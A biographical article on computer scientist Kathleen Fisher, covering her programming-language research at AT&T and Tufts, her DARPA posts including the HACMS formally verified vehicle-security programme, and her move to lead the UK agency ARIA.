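# Kathleen Fisher: from programming language research to DARPA and ARIA

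## Fisher's posts, offices and honours

Kathleen Fisher is an American computer scientist who specialises in programming languages. Since February 2026 she has been chief executive of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with British public money. Earlier she worked as a researcher at AT&T Labs, as a professor at Tufts University in Massachusetts, and twice at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Her best-known work is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme she started at DARPA to build vehicle software that attackers could not take over.

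Fisher's career matters outside computer science because she went from proving theorems about programming languages to helping decide which research two governments fund, and she brought a technical conviction to that work. In *Managing my life, my career, and the little bumps along the way*, Fisher (2025) told students that engineers already know how to build secure software but often choose not to, and that current practice amounts to patching holes after the fact. She said that using formal methods to change this was a large part of what motivated her.

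### Formal methods, DARPA and ARIA

Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. They give a stronger guarantee than testing, which runs the program on a sample of inputs and can miss failures caused by others. For example, a tester might send a million messages to the part of a drone's software that reads incoming radio messages. An engineer using formal methods would write down a requirement, such as that no message can make the code write outside its own area of memory, and prove that it holds for every possible message. The guarantee covers only what is in the specification and depends on the proof's assumptions, so a fault that nobody thought to rule out may remain. In ARIA's interview *100 days in* (2026), Fisher called formal methods in some ways "the epitome of trust" and also "really hard to work with".

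DARPA is part of the US Department of Defense and pays universities and companies to do research for it. Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* credits the agency with helping to invent the internet and GPS. DARPA organises its work into programmes with end dates. The most important person in a programme is its manager, who thinks it up, wins approval for it, picks the research teams and monitors their progress. Programme managers serve a fixed term of a few years, which DARPA (2026) calls a "tour of duty", and then return to a university or a company. The directors of DARPA's offices rank above them. Fisher has been both a programme manager and an office director at the Information Innovation Office (I2O), which covers computing, cybersecurity and AI. She advised students that a proposal to the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, should describe a scientific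 advance and its benefits to society, while a proposal to DARPA should explain how the work will "change the world" and treat the science as secondary.

Parliament created ARIA with DARPA as the inspiration, and the agency began work in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds it (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*), and its budget for the first five years was £800 million. ARIA's Programme Directors do much the same job as DARPA's programme managers and also serve limited terms. ARIA (2026) argues that the deadline forces them to cut projects that are not working and put more into promising ones. But ARIA's purpose is much wider than DARPA's, which is national security. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, told Gilliam, in *Inside ARIA, the UK's Bet to Build Scientific Revolutions*, that the agency was "not set up to be a DARPA"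 and that it was not obvious how an American model from 70 years ago would translate to Britain.

### The posts in order

Most of the dates below come from Fisher's employers. Tufts University gives the dates of her degrees, Tufts University's *Kathleen Fisher* gives her years as department chair, and DARPA's *Kathleen Fisher* gives the dates of her posts at that agency. The dates she started at Tufts and left DARPA are less certain than the rest.

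| Dates | Post or degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | BSc | Stanford University |
| 1996 | PhD in computer science | Stanford University |
| 1996–2011 | Researcher, later principal member of technical staff | AT&T Labs |
| 2008–2011 | Consulting professor | Stanford University |
| 2011–2014 | Programme manager, I2O | DARPA |
| 2011 (probably)–2021 | Professor of computer science | Tufts University |
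| 2016–2021 | Chair of the computer science department | Tufts University |
| October 2021–April 2022 | Deputy director, I2O | DARPA |
| May 2022–autumn 2025 (probably) | Director, I2O | DARPA |
| By November 2025 | Director, Cybersecurity Initiative | RAND |
| February 2026 onwards | Chief executive (announced 19 November 2025) | ARIA |

"My career has been almost entirely accidental," Fisher said in the Computing Research Association's *Interview with Kathleen Fisher*. She took her first computing class at Stanford because she was embarrassed to own a fairly powerful computer she did not know how to use. In her second class, the instructor introduced the halting problem, the problem of writing a program that can determine whether any other program will ever stop. No such program can exist, and the proof is short. Fisher was hooked by the idea that something so useful could be provably impossible.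 She planned to stay one more year for a master's degree, mainly to put off a decision, but the first professor she asked for a reference told her to do a PhD instead. She thought about it for an evening, and went on to write a thesis on type systems, the rules by which a programming language rejects certain faulty programs before they run.

Fisher went to AT&T in 1996 because the academic job market in computer science was poor. She turned down two postdoctoral fellowships that year. To keep a return to a university possible, she taught classes while at AT&T, made sure her name appeared on the teaching evaluations, and practised writing grant applications. Her principle, she told students, was that "the only real job security is being hirable". She told ARIA's interviewer that she had arrived from Stanford interested in research for its own sake, and had learned at AT&T to ask why a result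 mattered to anyone else.

Fisher left AT&T in 2011 to become a programme manager at DARPA, and seems to have taken a professorship at Tufts at about the same time. Chemistry World's *Kathleen Fisher* dates the professorship from 2011, and SPLASH, the umbrella event for a conference she helped run that year, lists her under Tufts. However, Tufts's engineering school places the DARPA job "before joining Tufts", Fisher herself spoke of taking the job "at DARPA and then Tufts", and students' notes on her 2025 talk date the full professorship from 2014. Most likely, Tufts appointed her in 2011 and she began working there in earnest when her DARPA term ended. This fits the course list on her personal page at Tufts, where her Tufts teaching begins in autumn 2014. The 2011 date is less certain than the 2014 one, because conference sites often fill in affiliations years later. Fisher explained that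 she had worked remotely for six years and took the new jobs when her circumstances became more flexible.

Fisher chaired the computer science department at Tufts from 2016 to 2021, when she left for I2O, according to the university. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) was therefore wrong to introduce her that November as the current chair. The Foresight Institute's *Kathleen Fisher*, written while she was running I2O, lists her only as an adjunct professor at Tufts. The mistake may come from her personal page at Tufts, which still describes her as chair and whose newest item is about spring 2018.

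Fisher joined I2O as deputy director in October 2021 and became director in May 2022. In their notes, the students merged the two posts and listed her as director from 2021. At some point in these years she could have become a dean at Northeastern University in Boston. She told the students that she stayed at I2O because she had found that she enjoyed leadership.

DARPA's biography gives no end date for Fisher's directorship, but she most probably left between 22 September and 19 November 2025, and in any case no earlier than August. In August she was still speaking to reporters as I2O director at DEF CON, a hacker convention, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode released on 22 September, gives her the same title, although it could have been recorded some weeks earlier.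 By 19 November Lewin was describing her as a director at RAND, the California research organisation, in charge of its cybersecurity initiative.

She spent about seven years at DARPA over two terms, roughly three as a programme manager and four as deputy director and then director of one of its offices.

Fisher's stay at RAND was short. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, a podcast from December 2025, introduced her as the head of RAND's initiative and the next chief executive of ARIA. ARIA counted 29 May 2026 as her hundredth day, so she started on about 19 February. She said she was drawn by the chance to combine what she had valued in each earlier job, this time for the general good and not for defence alone.

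### SIGPLAN and other service

For most of this time Fisher also held unpaid offices in her profession. The main ones were in SIGPLAN, the programming languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which is the main society of computer scientists. SIGPLAN runs conferences, circulates their proceedings, gives awards, and helps students pay for travel. The conferences matter most because computer scientists publish much of their best work at them. The programme chair leads the committee that reviews and selects the papers, and so has real influence over what the field reads that year.

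ACM lists Fisher as a member at large of SIGPLAN's executive committee from 2001 to 2003, vice chair from 2003 to 2007, chair from 2007 to 2009 and past chair from 2009 to 2012. Fisher (2009) reported in *SIGPLAN Open Meeting* that the group had lengthened its officers' terms from two years to three while she was chair, because committee members felt they had only just learned the job when their terms ended, and because three years is long enough to take on a bigger project. Her term as past chair was one of the new three-year terms.

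She was programme chair of three of SIGPLAN's leading conferences: ICFP, on functional programming, in 2004; OOPSLA, which grew out of object-oriented programming, in 2011; and PLDI, on the design and implementation of languages, in 2019. SPLASH's website lists her as "General Chair" for 2011, but this is probably a clerical error, since the title appears in the list of OOPSLA's programme committee, and SIGPLAN and DARPA both list her as programme chair. She was general chair, responsible for the event as a whole, at ICFP in 2015. She was also an associate editor of *TOPLAS*, the ACM's programming languages journal, and an editor of the *Journal of Functional Programming*.

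SIGPLAN gave Fisher its Distinguished Service Award in 2013, the year after she left its executive committee, whose sitting members cannot receive the award. The citation in SIGPLAN's *Distinguished Service Award* highlights two pieces of work, one of which concerned teaching. Fisher thought the standard recommendations for computer science degrees neglected programming languages. She led a workshop and a wider campaign that won the subject more room in the ACM curriculum, including new emphasis on type systems and static analysis (checking a program without running it). SIGPLAN also credited Dan Grossman, whom it honoured in 2015, as largely responsible for the revisions that brought up-to-date language topics back into the 2013 curriculum.

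The other was the Programming Languages Mentoring Workshop, which tries to draw students into research careers in the field. Fisher started it with Ron Garcia and Stephanie Weirich, and they raised the money for the first one, held in Philadelphia in 2012 alongside POPL, another of SIGPLAN's big conferences. Mike Hicks, a later SIGPLAN chair, extended the workshop to all four of the group's main conferences. SIGPLAN cited Weirich's part in founding it when she won the same service award in 2025. By then Fisher had served on the committee that chose the winners for 2022, 2023 and 2024, while running I2O.

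She has admitted to doing more of this work than most mentors, perhaps all of them, would recommend. She said she did it because she cared about her communities and wanted them to run well. She also told the Computing Research Association that it had taught her to manage large groups and budgets and had led to several research collaborations. She later directed a DARPA office, so it is easy to believe that the work taught her to manage.

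Fisher also held posts at the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. She co-chaired its Committee on the Status of Women for three years, and SIGAda's *HILT 2012* (2012), a conference programme, lists her in that post. In 2020 and 2021 she sat on the council of the Computing Community Consortium, a body within the association. The association's *Kathleen Fisher*, from those years, also lists her as chair of ISAT, DARPA's study group on information science and technology. She had previously been its vice chair. This work kept her connected to DARPA between her two terms as an official there, so her return in 2021 was a smaller change than the table suggests. She has also been a trustee of Harvey Mudd College in California.

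### Honours

Fisher's first major honour was the Hertz Fellowship, an award for doctoral students, which she won in 1994. The Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher, PhD* also records that the ACM named her a Distinguished Member in 2007 and a Fellow in 2010. The ACM made her a Fellow for "contributions to programming language design, theory, and practice" and for her service to computing. In 2015 she joined the committee that assesses candidates for the fellowship, and she chaired it in 2019. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, the largest general scientific society in the United States, elected her a Fellow in 2021. Her papers have also won prizes, including a best paper award at PLDI in 2011 and a distinguished paper award there in 2012, both shared with co-authors.

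Fisher became an ACM Fellow a year before she first worked at DARPA, so the fellowship was not for her work on HACMS. SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher* notes that in 2023 DARPA gave HACMS, which Fisher created, its "Game Changer" award for the most influential programme of the decade. The award was for the programme as a whole, including the work of the research teams DARPA paid to build and attack the software.

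## Programming language research at Stanford, AT&T and Tufts

In *Dr. Kathleen Fisher*, an episode of the podcast Building Better Systems recorded while she was chair at Tufts, Fisher said that programming language theory is probably never the most strategic choice for a doctoral student. She chose it because she found the mathematics beautiful and liked both the problem and her supervisor, John Mitchell. Only other theorists used her work with Mitchell, but her later work at AT&T, which began with other people's problems, was used more widely.

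### Objects that gain new methods

Programmers in many languages build software out of objects. An object combines data with methods, the operations it can perform, and other code uses the object by sending it a message that names a method. If the object has no method of that name, the program fails with a "message not understood" error. A type system can prevent this by listing each object's methods and rejecting any program that might send a message not on the list. This is easy if the list never changes, but Fisher's 1996 thesis dealt with languages in which a programmer can add methods to an existing object. *A prototype-based approach* (2018) gives JavaScript as the best-known language of this family and notes that such languages usually don't check types before the program runs.

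Fisher did the groundwork with Mitchell and Furio Honsell, of the University of Udine. *A lambda calculus of objects and method specialization* (Mitchell, Honsell and Fisher, 1993) presented a first version of their calculus, and a 1994 paper with the same title (Fisher, Honsell and Mitchell, 1994) gave the full one. The lambda calculus is a notation for functions, small enough that theorists can prove things about every program written in it. Fisher, Mitchell and Honsell added an empty object and operations for sending a message, adding a new method and replacing an old one. When an object receives a message, the calculus finds the method and passes it the whole object, so that the method can send further messages to that object.

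Their main example is a point on a line. The point has a method `x`, which returns 3, and a method `move`, which returns a copy of the point shifted by a given distance. Moving it by 2 gives a point whose `x` is 5. Adding a method `colour`, which returns red, makes a coloured point. Moving the coloured point by 2 gives a point at 5 that is still red, even though whoever wrote `move` knew nothing about colours.

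The program works, but an ordinary type system gets it wrong. If the type of `move` says that it returns a point, the type checker forgets the colour as soon as the point moves, and rejects a harmless program that then asks for it. Fisher and her co-authors instead gave `move` the type

int → t

where t stands for the type of whatever object the method now belongs to. In the plain point t means "point", and in the coloured point it means "coloured point". They called this method specialisation.

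A new method must behave correctly in every later extension of the object, and the typing rule for adding methods checks this. Suppose a second point has a `move` method that calls the original point's `move` and returns the result. The two points respond identically to every message. If each is given a colour, however, the second loses its colour when it moves, because its `move` returns a copy of the original, colourless point. Fisher and colleagues therefore gave the two points different types. They then proved that each step of a computation preserves the type of an expression, and that a program with a valid type never ends in a "message not understood" error.

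Mitchell had described method specialisation in an earlier paper, which proposed a tentative type system but did not analyse it. The joint work simplified the rules and supplied the proof. The 1994 paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order does not show who did what. In the tutorial *Extensible Objects*, Bono calls the result the first calculus with a formal type system for extensible objects.

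### Hiding a method safely

The 1994 calculus lacked subtyping, which most object-oriented programmers take for granted. With subtyping, code that needs only a plain point can also accept a coloured one and ignore the extra method. Bono and Liquori explain in *A Subtyping for the Fisher-Honsell-Mitchell Lambda Calculus of Objects* why the original rules could not allow this. A programmer may add a method only to an object that does not already have it, so an object with that method hidden cannot stand in for one that lacks it.

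As an example of the danger, suppose that every plain point has two methods, `x` and `brightness`, which both return numbers. A coloured point also has `colour`, which returns a numerical colour code, and its `brightness` method divides that code by 10.

1. A programmer passes the coloured point to code that expects a plain point. The type checker now knows only about `x` and `brightness`.
2. That code adds a method of its own called `colour`, which returns the word "red". The checker sees no existing `colour` and allows it. The new method replaces the old one.
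3. Someone asks for the brightness. The old code fetches `colour`, gets a word where it expects a number, and tries to divide "red" by 10.

Each step looks legal by itself, but together they break the program. Fisher and Mitchell (1995), in *A Delegation-based Object Calculus with Subtyping*, prevented this by giving objects two kinds of type. An object with a "pro" type, short for prototype, can gain and replace methods but cannot hide them. An object with an "obj" type is sealed and can only receive messages, so hiding its methods is safe. An object can go from "pro" to "obj" but never back. In the example, the coloured point has to become an "obj" before it can pass as a plain point, and the checker then rejects step 2 because a sealed object cannot be extended. If it stays a "pro", `colour` remains visible and the checker rejects step 2 because the method already exists.

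Sealing also prevents a related fault, because code cannot replace anything in a sealed object. In Bono's example of the fault, an object holds a positive number and a method that takes its logarithm. If other code is allowed to treat the number as any integer, that code can replace it with a negative one, and the logarithm fails.

In *An Interpretation of Extensible Objects*, Boudol and Dal-Zilio explained why the two kinds of type work. They translated each prototype into a record with two fields, one for inheriting from the object and one for sending it messages. Sealing the object amounts to giving up the inheritance field. They based their type system on a simplified version of the one in Fisher's thesis, and thought the translation justified her and Mitchell's rules.

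The solution does not work for all objects. Bono points out that an object cannot be sealed if one of its methods takes another object of the same type as its argument, as a method for comparing two points does. A coloured point's comparison method would need another coloured point, but might get a plain one. Bono and Liquori proposed a different rule, under which the type system records which methods each method uses and lets a programmer hide only those that no remaining method needs. That would forbid hiding `colour` here, since `brightness` uses it.

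In *Privacy via Subsumption*, Riecke and Stone (2002) argued that restrictions on hiding were bad engineering because they made programmers reveal the private details of their code. They instead changed how programs run, giving each method a permanent internal name, so that the old `brightness` keeps using the old `colour` even after someone adds a new one. This is more flexible, but a programmer who adds a method when she meant to replace one gets a different result without warning. Which solution is better depends on whether one would rather have the mistake rejected or made harmless.

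The thesis also used extensible objects to explain classes, the templates from which languages such as Java and C++ make objects. Bono sums up its model as "Classes = Extensible Objects + Encapsulation", with encapsulation meaning that an object's inner workings are hidden from outside code.

Fisher returned to classes in Moby, a language she designed with John Reppy of Bell Labs. In *The Design of a Class Mechanism for Moby* (1999), Fisher and Reppy argued that classes in C++ and Java do too much, because they control both inheritance and which code can see what. Moby used classes only for inheritance and left visibility to modules, the units into which ML-family languages divide a program. Programmers could combine the two to get the usual features of classes. Fisher, Reppy and Riecke later designed a calculus for compiling such classes. Moby was a research language and was never widely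 used.

### Hancock and the change at AT&T

Fisher said that after AT&T hired her, her new employers wondered, "why do we have a PL theory person?" She decided to do something they would find useful, and began to design domain-specific languages, small languages built for one kind of task. She found that what she really liked was solving problems, whatever the field. She told ARIA that the change had been "transformative" for her career. It was probably more gradual than she makes it sound, since the Moby paper came out three years after she joined.

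The problem that won her employers over belonged to AT&T's statisticians. Corinna Cortes and Daryl Pregibon were building a profile, or signature, of every telephone customer from the calls each one made. A signature might contain a customer's usual number of minutes of international calls per day. Each night a program blended the day's calls into it, for example by the rule

new value = 0.15 × today's value + 0.85 × old value

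With these weights, a customer who usually makes 20 minutes of international calls and today makes 80 gets a new value of 29. The profile follows gradual changes in habits, and a day that differs greatly from it may be a sign of fraud.

The arithmetic was simple, but Fisher recalled about 350 million calls a day and about as many customers, and each day's calls had to be processed before the next day's arrived. The statisticians wrote their programs by hand in C, a general-purpose language that leaves the programmer to manage memory and disks, and could store only two bytes per customer. That was enough for some marketing, but they wanted to catch fraud. They were also spending their time on systems programming, which they disliked, and were close to giving up on new signatures.

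Fisher and her colleague Anne Rogers built Hancock, a language in which statisticians wrote what should happen to one customer's profile. The compiler produced the code that read the calls, packed the data into as few bits as possible and moved the profiles on and off disk. According to Fisher, this raised the limit on profile size from two bytes per customer to 120. For 350 million customers, that is an increase from 0.7 gigabytes to 42. Before Hancock existed, Fisher and Rogers showed the statisticians a mock-up of how their programs would look in it, and the statisticians recognised what they had wanted to write all along.

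Cortes, Fisher, Pregibon, Rogers and Frederick Smith described the language in *Hancock* (2000), presented at KDD, a conference on data mining. They reported streams of several gigabytes a day and hundreds of millions of signatures, which matches the scale Fisher recalled. They wanted the language not only for speed but also because the old C programs had sacrificed readability for performance, which made them hard to check and maintain. Some twenty years later, Fisher said on Building Better Systems that Hancock saved AT&T hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That figure is her own, and part of the saving must have come from the statisticians' methods, but the language was clearly in real use.

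Fisher thought Hancock had been lucky in its users. People are reluctant to learn a new language, but only a few researchers had to learn this one, and they were desperate. Everyone else at AT&T got the results through a web page. She advised others to write an ordinary library of functions for an existing language unless they had a compelling reason to design a new one. A good reason might be that a deliberately limited language is easier for tools to analyse, or that one description can produce several programs.

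### PADS

Her next language, PADS, built on that last idea. Looking back at Hancock, Fisher found that the hardest part of writing signature programs was still describing the incoming data, because it never quite matched its documentation. She and Robert Gruber, a colleague at AT&T, designed a language in which a programmer describes a format once and gets the tools to handle it. They published it in *PADS* (2005).

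Take a simplified web server log, in which each line gives the address of a visitor's computer, a response code and the number of bytes sent:

```
207.136.97.49 200 30
207.136.97.50 200 -
```

A PADS description of it could look like this:

```
Precord Pstruct entry_t {
       Pip     client;
  ' '; Puint16 response : 100 <= response && response < 600;
  ' '; Puint32 length;
};
```

`Precord` means that each entry takes up one line, and `Pstruct` means that its parts come in the order given. The visitor's address comes first, then a space, then a response code that must be between 100 and 599, then another space and a whole number. The PADS compiler uses these few lines to generate a parser, the part of a program that turns raw text into organised data.

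The second log line breaks the rules because it has a dash where the length should be. Many handwritten parsers would stop there or silently record something wrong. The PADS parser returns the best reading it can, and a separate record of what was wrong and where, then goes on to the next line. The program using the data can then determine whether a missing length matters.

The compiler also generated a program to print the data back in its original format, converters to other formats, and a tool that summarised each field. Fisher said the summary was very useful at AT&T when a new data feed arrived, because it showed at once which fields were empty, which held only two values and which were full of errors. In one web log that Fisher and Gruber examined, between 6 and 7 per cent of the length fields were errors because they contained a dash instead of a number. A programmer who knew this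 could change the description to accept either.

Fisher, Yitzhak Mandelbaum and David Walker, of Princeton University, gave languages of this kind a mathematical foundation in *The Next 700 Data Description Languages* (2006). Fisher said they had also looked at whether data stays the same after being read in and printed out again, and that blank spaces made this surprisingly complicated. PADS had versions for C, ML and Haskell. She and her colleagues later used a language called Forest to apply the same approach to collections of files.

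### From dirt to shovels

Someone still had to write the PADS description, which could take hours or days for a complicated format. Fisher, Walker, Kenny Zhu and Peter White tried to remove that step in *From Dirt to Shovels* (2008), which presents a program that works out a description from a sample of the data. In the title, the dirt is the raw data and the shovels are the tools for handling it.

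1. It cuts the sample into chunks, usually lines, and each chunk into tokens such as numbers, words, addresses, spaces and punctuation marks.
2. It counts how often each kind of token occurs in each chunk. In the log above, every line has exactly two spaces. A token that occurs the same number of times in nearly every chunk probably separates fields, so the program splits the lines at the spaces into three columns.
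3. It repeats the analysis on each column. If a token occurs in most chunks but a varying number of times, as commas do in lists of different lengths, the program guesses that the column is a list. If the chunks have little in common, it guesses that there are alternatives. The last column of the log becomes "a number or a dash".
4. It scores the description and tries to improve it with a set of rewriting rules, keeping the changes that lower the score. It may find, for instance, that a field never changes, or that one field gives the length of another.

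The score decides how specific the description should be. It is

length of the description + length of the data when encoded with its help

and lower is better. A description that says only "any text" is very short but does nothing to compress the data. One that lists every line in the sample compresses the data perfectly but is as long as the sample itself. The best description lies between the two and captures the regularities without memorising the accidents. The program passes it to the PADS compiler, which generates the tools.

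The four authors found that the running time grew in proportion to the size of the sample, and that inference took seconds. Often less than 5 per cent of the available data was enough for an accurate description. This is a strong result for the logs and tables they tried it on, though the description will omit any format variation too rare to appear in the sample. Fisher acknowledged that the method would be hopeless against data designed to defeat it. She said most data comes from "a semi clueless person", and for such data the method recovers the structure reasonably well. A programmer can then correct the description by hand, which is much easier than writing one from scratch.

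Fisher said in the interview that PADS was "still kind of alive". AT&T had used its tools on real data feeds, but she thought some of the remaining ideas, such as generating realistic test data from a description, needed engineering more than research.

### Data structures from a specification

Her personal page at Tufts lists format inference with other work on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a high-level description or from examples. The two PLDI papers that won prizes in 2011 and 2012 are also about program synthesis. Fisher wrote both with Peter Hawkins, Alex Aiken, Martin Rinard and Mooly Sagiv. Hawkins is listed first on both, and the other four are in alphabetical order, so he most likely led the work.

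*Data Representation Synthesis* (2011) deals with programs that have to find the same information in several ways. An operating system, for example, needs to look up a process by its number, but also to list all the processes that are asleep. A programmer would normally keep two linked data structures and update both after every change, and could easily forget one. Hawkins and his co-authors let the programmer describe the information as a single table, with columns for process number, state and processor time, and specify that the process number determines the other columns. The programmer also chooses the table's layout in memory, and the compiler writes the code to search and update it. They proved that this code always behaves as the table should. When they put it into existing programs, it was simpler than the handwritten code it replaced and about as fast.

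*Concurrent Data Representation Synthesis* (2012) extended the method to programs that do several things at once. Such programs use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data at the same moment, and misplaced locks can lead to corrupted data or leave two tasks waiting for each other forever. The compiler now placed the locks and guaranteed that neither problem would occur. It could also generate many correct versions of the same program, test them and keep the fastest, which the five authors demonstrated on a benchmark that stores and searches a graph. Both papers had working compilers, but the method remained research.

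At Tufts, Fisher went back to domain-specific languages. *The Joy of Tech*, a Tufts Now profile written after her return from DARPA, describes a project with her colleague Samuel Guyer to make such languages easier to build. Her work on messy data had meanwhile taken on a second purpose, security. At AT&T the bad data had mostly come from careless people and faulty machines, but a parser that mishandles unexpected input can also let an attacker into the system. Tufts University lists her research interest as making it "easier, safer, and faster to ingest untrusted or ill-formed data".

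## DARPA programmes and how they were tested

Fisher started HACMS in August 2012, during her first term at DARPA. By then, vehicles had become an easy target for hackers. A modern car contains dozens of small, interconnected computers that control its brakes, engine, steering and locks. In 2010 the researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that someone who plugged into a car's diagnostic port could replace the software on every one of them. A year later they did it without touching the car. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards wrote in *The HACMS program* (2017) that they concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them against many vehicles at once.

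Many of these attacks exploit ordinary programming errors. For instance, a program might copy an incoming message into a space too small for it, so that the surplus overwrites other data and lets an attacker take control. HACMS rested on the idea that software built with formal methods would not contain such errors. Two existing pieces of software, seL4 and CompCert, gave DARPA some confidence that this was possible. An Australian team had proved the correctness of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), and the French designer of CompCert, a compiler, had proved that it translates programs faithfully.

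DARPA divided the researchers into an air team and a ground team. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the air team, which also included Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian laboratory behind seL4. The ground team included General Motors and several universities. A separate Red Team of professional hackers, led by Draper Laboratory, attacked what the others built.

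Each team had one vehicle that every researcher could inspect and one with restricted access. The air team had a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The ground team had a small robot and an American car. The air team developed its tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter, which also tested whether anyone besides the tools' inventors could use them. The fullest published results are for the two aircraft.

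### How the parts fit together

"We've given up trying to verify legacy code," Fisher told Seffers and Ackerman, in *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability*. The air team wrote new code for the critical functions and isolated much of the rest. The helicopter's camera software, for example, ran on Linux, a large operating system that almost certainly contains flaws. Suppose that an attacker has complete control of it and wants to send the helicopter off course. Four defences stand in the way:

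1. The camera software runs in its own partition on top of seL4. The proof of seL4 guarantees that a program in one partition cannot alter another's memory or send it anything except through channels the designers have opened.
2. One such channel exists, because the camera has to pass data to the critical software. The attacker could send a malformed message through it. But Galois wrote a domain-specific language called Ivory for the critical code, and its type system rejects programs that might write outside their own memory.
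3. The designers might have left another route open by mistake. Rockwell Collins and Minnesota therefore built tools to check a formal model of the whole system. Each component has a contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees. The tools can check, for example, that every command reaching the flight controls has first passed through the component that authenticates it.
4. The finished system might differ from the model. Another tool prevents this by generating the connecting code and the system's settings directly from the model.

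Ivory, which Fisher did not design, is deliberately limited so that tools can reason about it. She had given this as one reason for designing a new language.

Boeing could not rewrite all of the helicopter's software, as the mission computer alone ran 87,000 lines of code. Its engineers first ran the old software, unchanged, on top of seL4. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains that this step adds no security by itself but makes the next ones possible. The engineers then split the software into partitions and rewrote the most critical ones. John Launchbury, Fisher's successor as programme manager, named the method after the seismic retrofit, in which builders strengthen an old building against earthquakes. DARPA had promised a "clean-slate" approach in *HACMS*, its original description of the programme. The retrofit was probably the more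 useful result, since few organisations can afford to replace all their software.

### The attack tests

The Red Team had the source code and all the design documents, and its members attended design meetings. At first they could attack only from a distance, but in later tests their attacks started from inside the aircraft.

| Stage | Programme manager | Attackers' starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
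| Start, 2012–13 | Fisher | Outside the original vehicles | Took over all four |
| End of Phase 1, about the start of 2014 | Fisher | Outside the rebuilt quadcopter | Did not get in |
| End of Phase 2, summer 2015 | Launchbury | Outside both aircraft, then in control of the camera partition | Did not get in from outside, or out of the partition |
| End of Phase 3, early 2017 | Richards (probably) | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick on the helicopter | Compromised some subsystems but not safe flight |

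The Red Team easily won the first round. Fisher said they had spent about a month on each vehicle, which she did not consider much effort, though her later paper gives six weeks. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) reported in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team broke into it within an hour and could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

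For Phase 1 the air team rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The quadcopter kept most of its functions, including roughly 80 per cent of its GPS waypoint navigation. The Red Team spent six weeks looking for a way to disrupt it by radio and found none.

The Phase 2 test was much harder. DARPA gave the attackers administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if they had already broken into it, and another six weeks. In one trial they attacked the quadcopter from there in flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying. The helicopter also flew with the new software that summer, 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

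By Phase 3 the helicopter also had a verified geofence, a program that overrides other commands if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. The final attacks simulated a malicious maintenance worker and a supplier who had tampered with the camera, and neither could make the helicopter leave that area.

### When the helicopter flew

ARIA dates the attack on the helicopter with two test pilots aboard to 2014, which is almost certainly wrong. Klein and colleagues date the in-flight attack to February 2017, and in 2016 Avionics Magazine's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* reported that the final flight test would take place in early 2017. ARIA may have confused the helicopter with the quadcopter, whose technology DARPA demonstrated in May 2014, according to Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*. In a 2025 account, DARPA dates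 the helicopter demonstration to 2016 instead. DARPA and ARIA both say there were two pilots, whereas Klein and colleagues mention only one.

The date affects how much credit Fisher should get for the result. Launchbury, the founder of Galois, joined DARPA in July 2014, and Galois' *John Launchbury to Join DARPA as Program Manager* listed HACMS among the programmes he would manage. He became director of I2O in September 2015. Raymond Richards, the third manager, arrived in January 2016 and probably took over HACMS about then. So Fisher conceived the programme and ran it until the quadcopter had first withstood the Red Team, but she left before the helicopter flew with the new software. Klein and colleagues thanked all three managers, and Fisher in particular for "the vision to start this program".

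### What the proofs cover

By the end of Phase 1, the air team had proved that the quadcopter's software never reads or writes memory it should not, discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. In Phase 2, the proofs about seL4 also showed that the partitions are isolated from one another.

Nobody proved that either aircraft was secure as a whole. The helicopter's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system because its hardware required it. The team accepted this because the mission computer, which ran seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified, and the helicopter's network code was ordinary C.

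The proofs also assume that the hardware works as described and that attackers cannot break the encryption. The tests excluded jamming, since nobody can stop an enemy from filling the radio spectrum with noise. The air team also assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, so someone who stole an operator's credentials could crash it with valid commands. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes the related criticism that the quadcopter's software would still be vulnerable if the communication protocol itself allowed a correctly formed message to do harm.

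CompCert shows how such assumptions can fail. In 2011 John Regehr, a computer scientist who tests compilers with randomly generated programs, reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part its designer had not yet verified and in the description of the hardware. Regehr's team used six years of processor time to test the verified part and found no case of the compiler producing wrong code, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

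A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only what the attackers thought of and had time to try. A better team, or the same team with more than six weeks, might have broken in. But attackers can discover that an assumption behind the proof is false, which the proof itself cannot do, so it was sensible to use both.

There was also no control group. The original quadcopter had practically no security, and an ordinary team could have improved it greatly by adding encryption and tidying up the code. The Phase 1 test can't separate that improvement from the effect of the formal methods. The Phase 2 test is more convincing, because the attackers began with full control of software on the same computer and still could not get any further.

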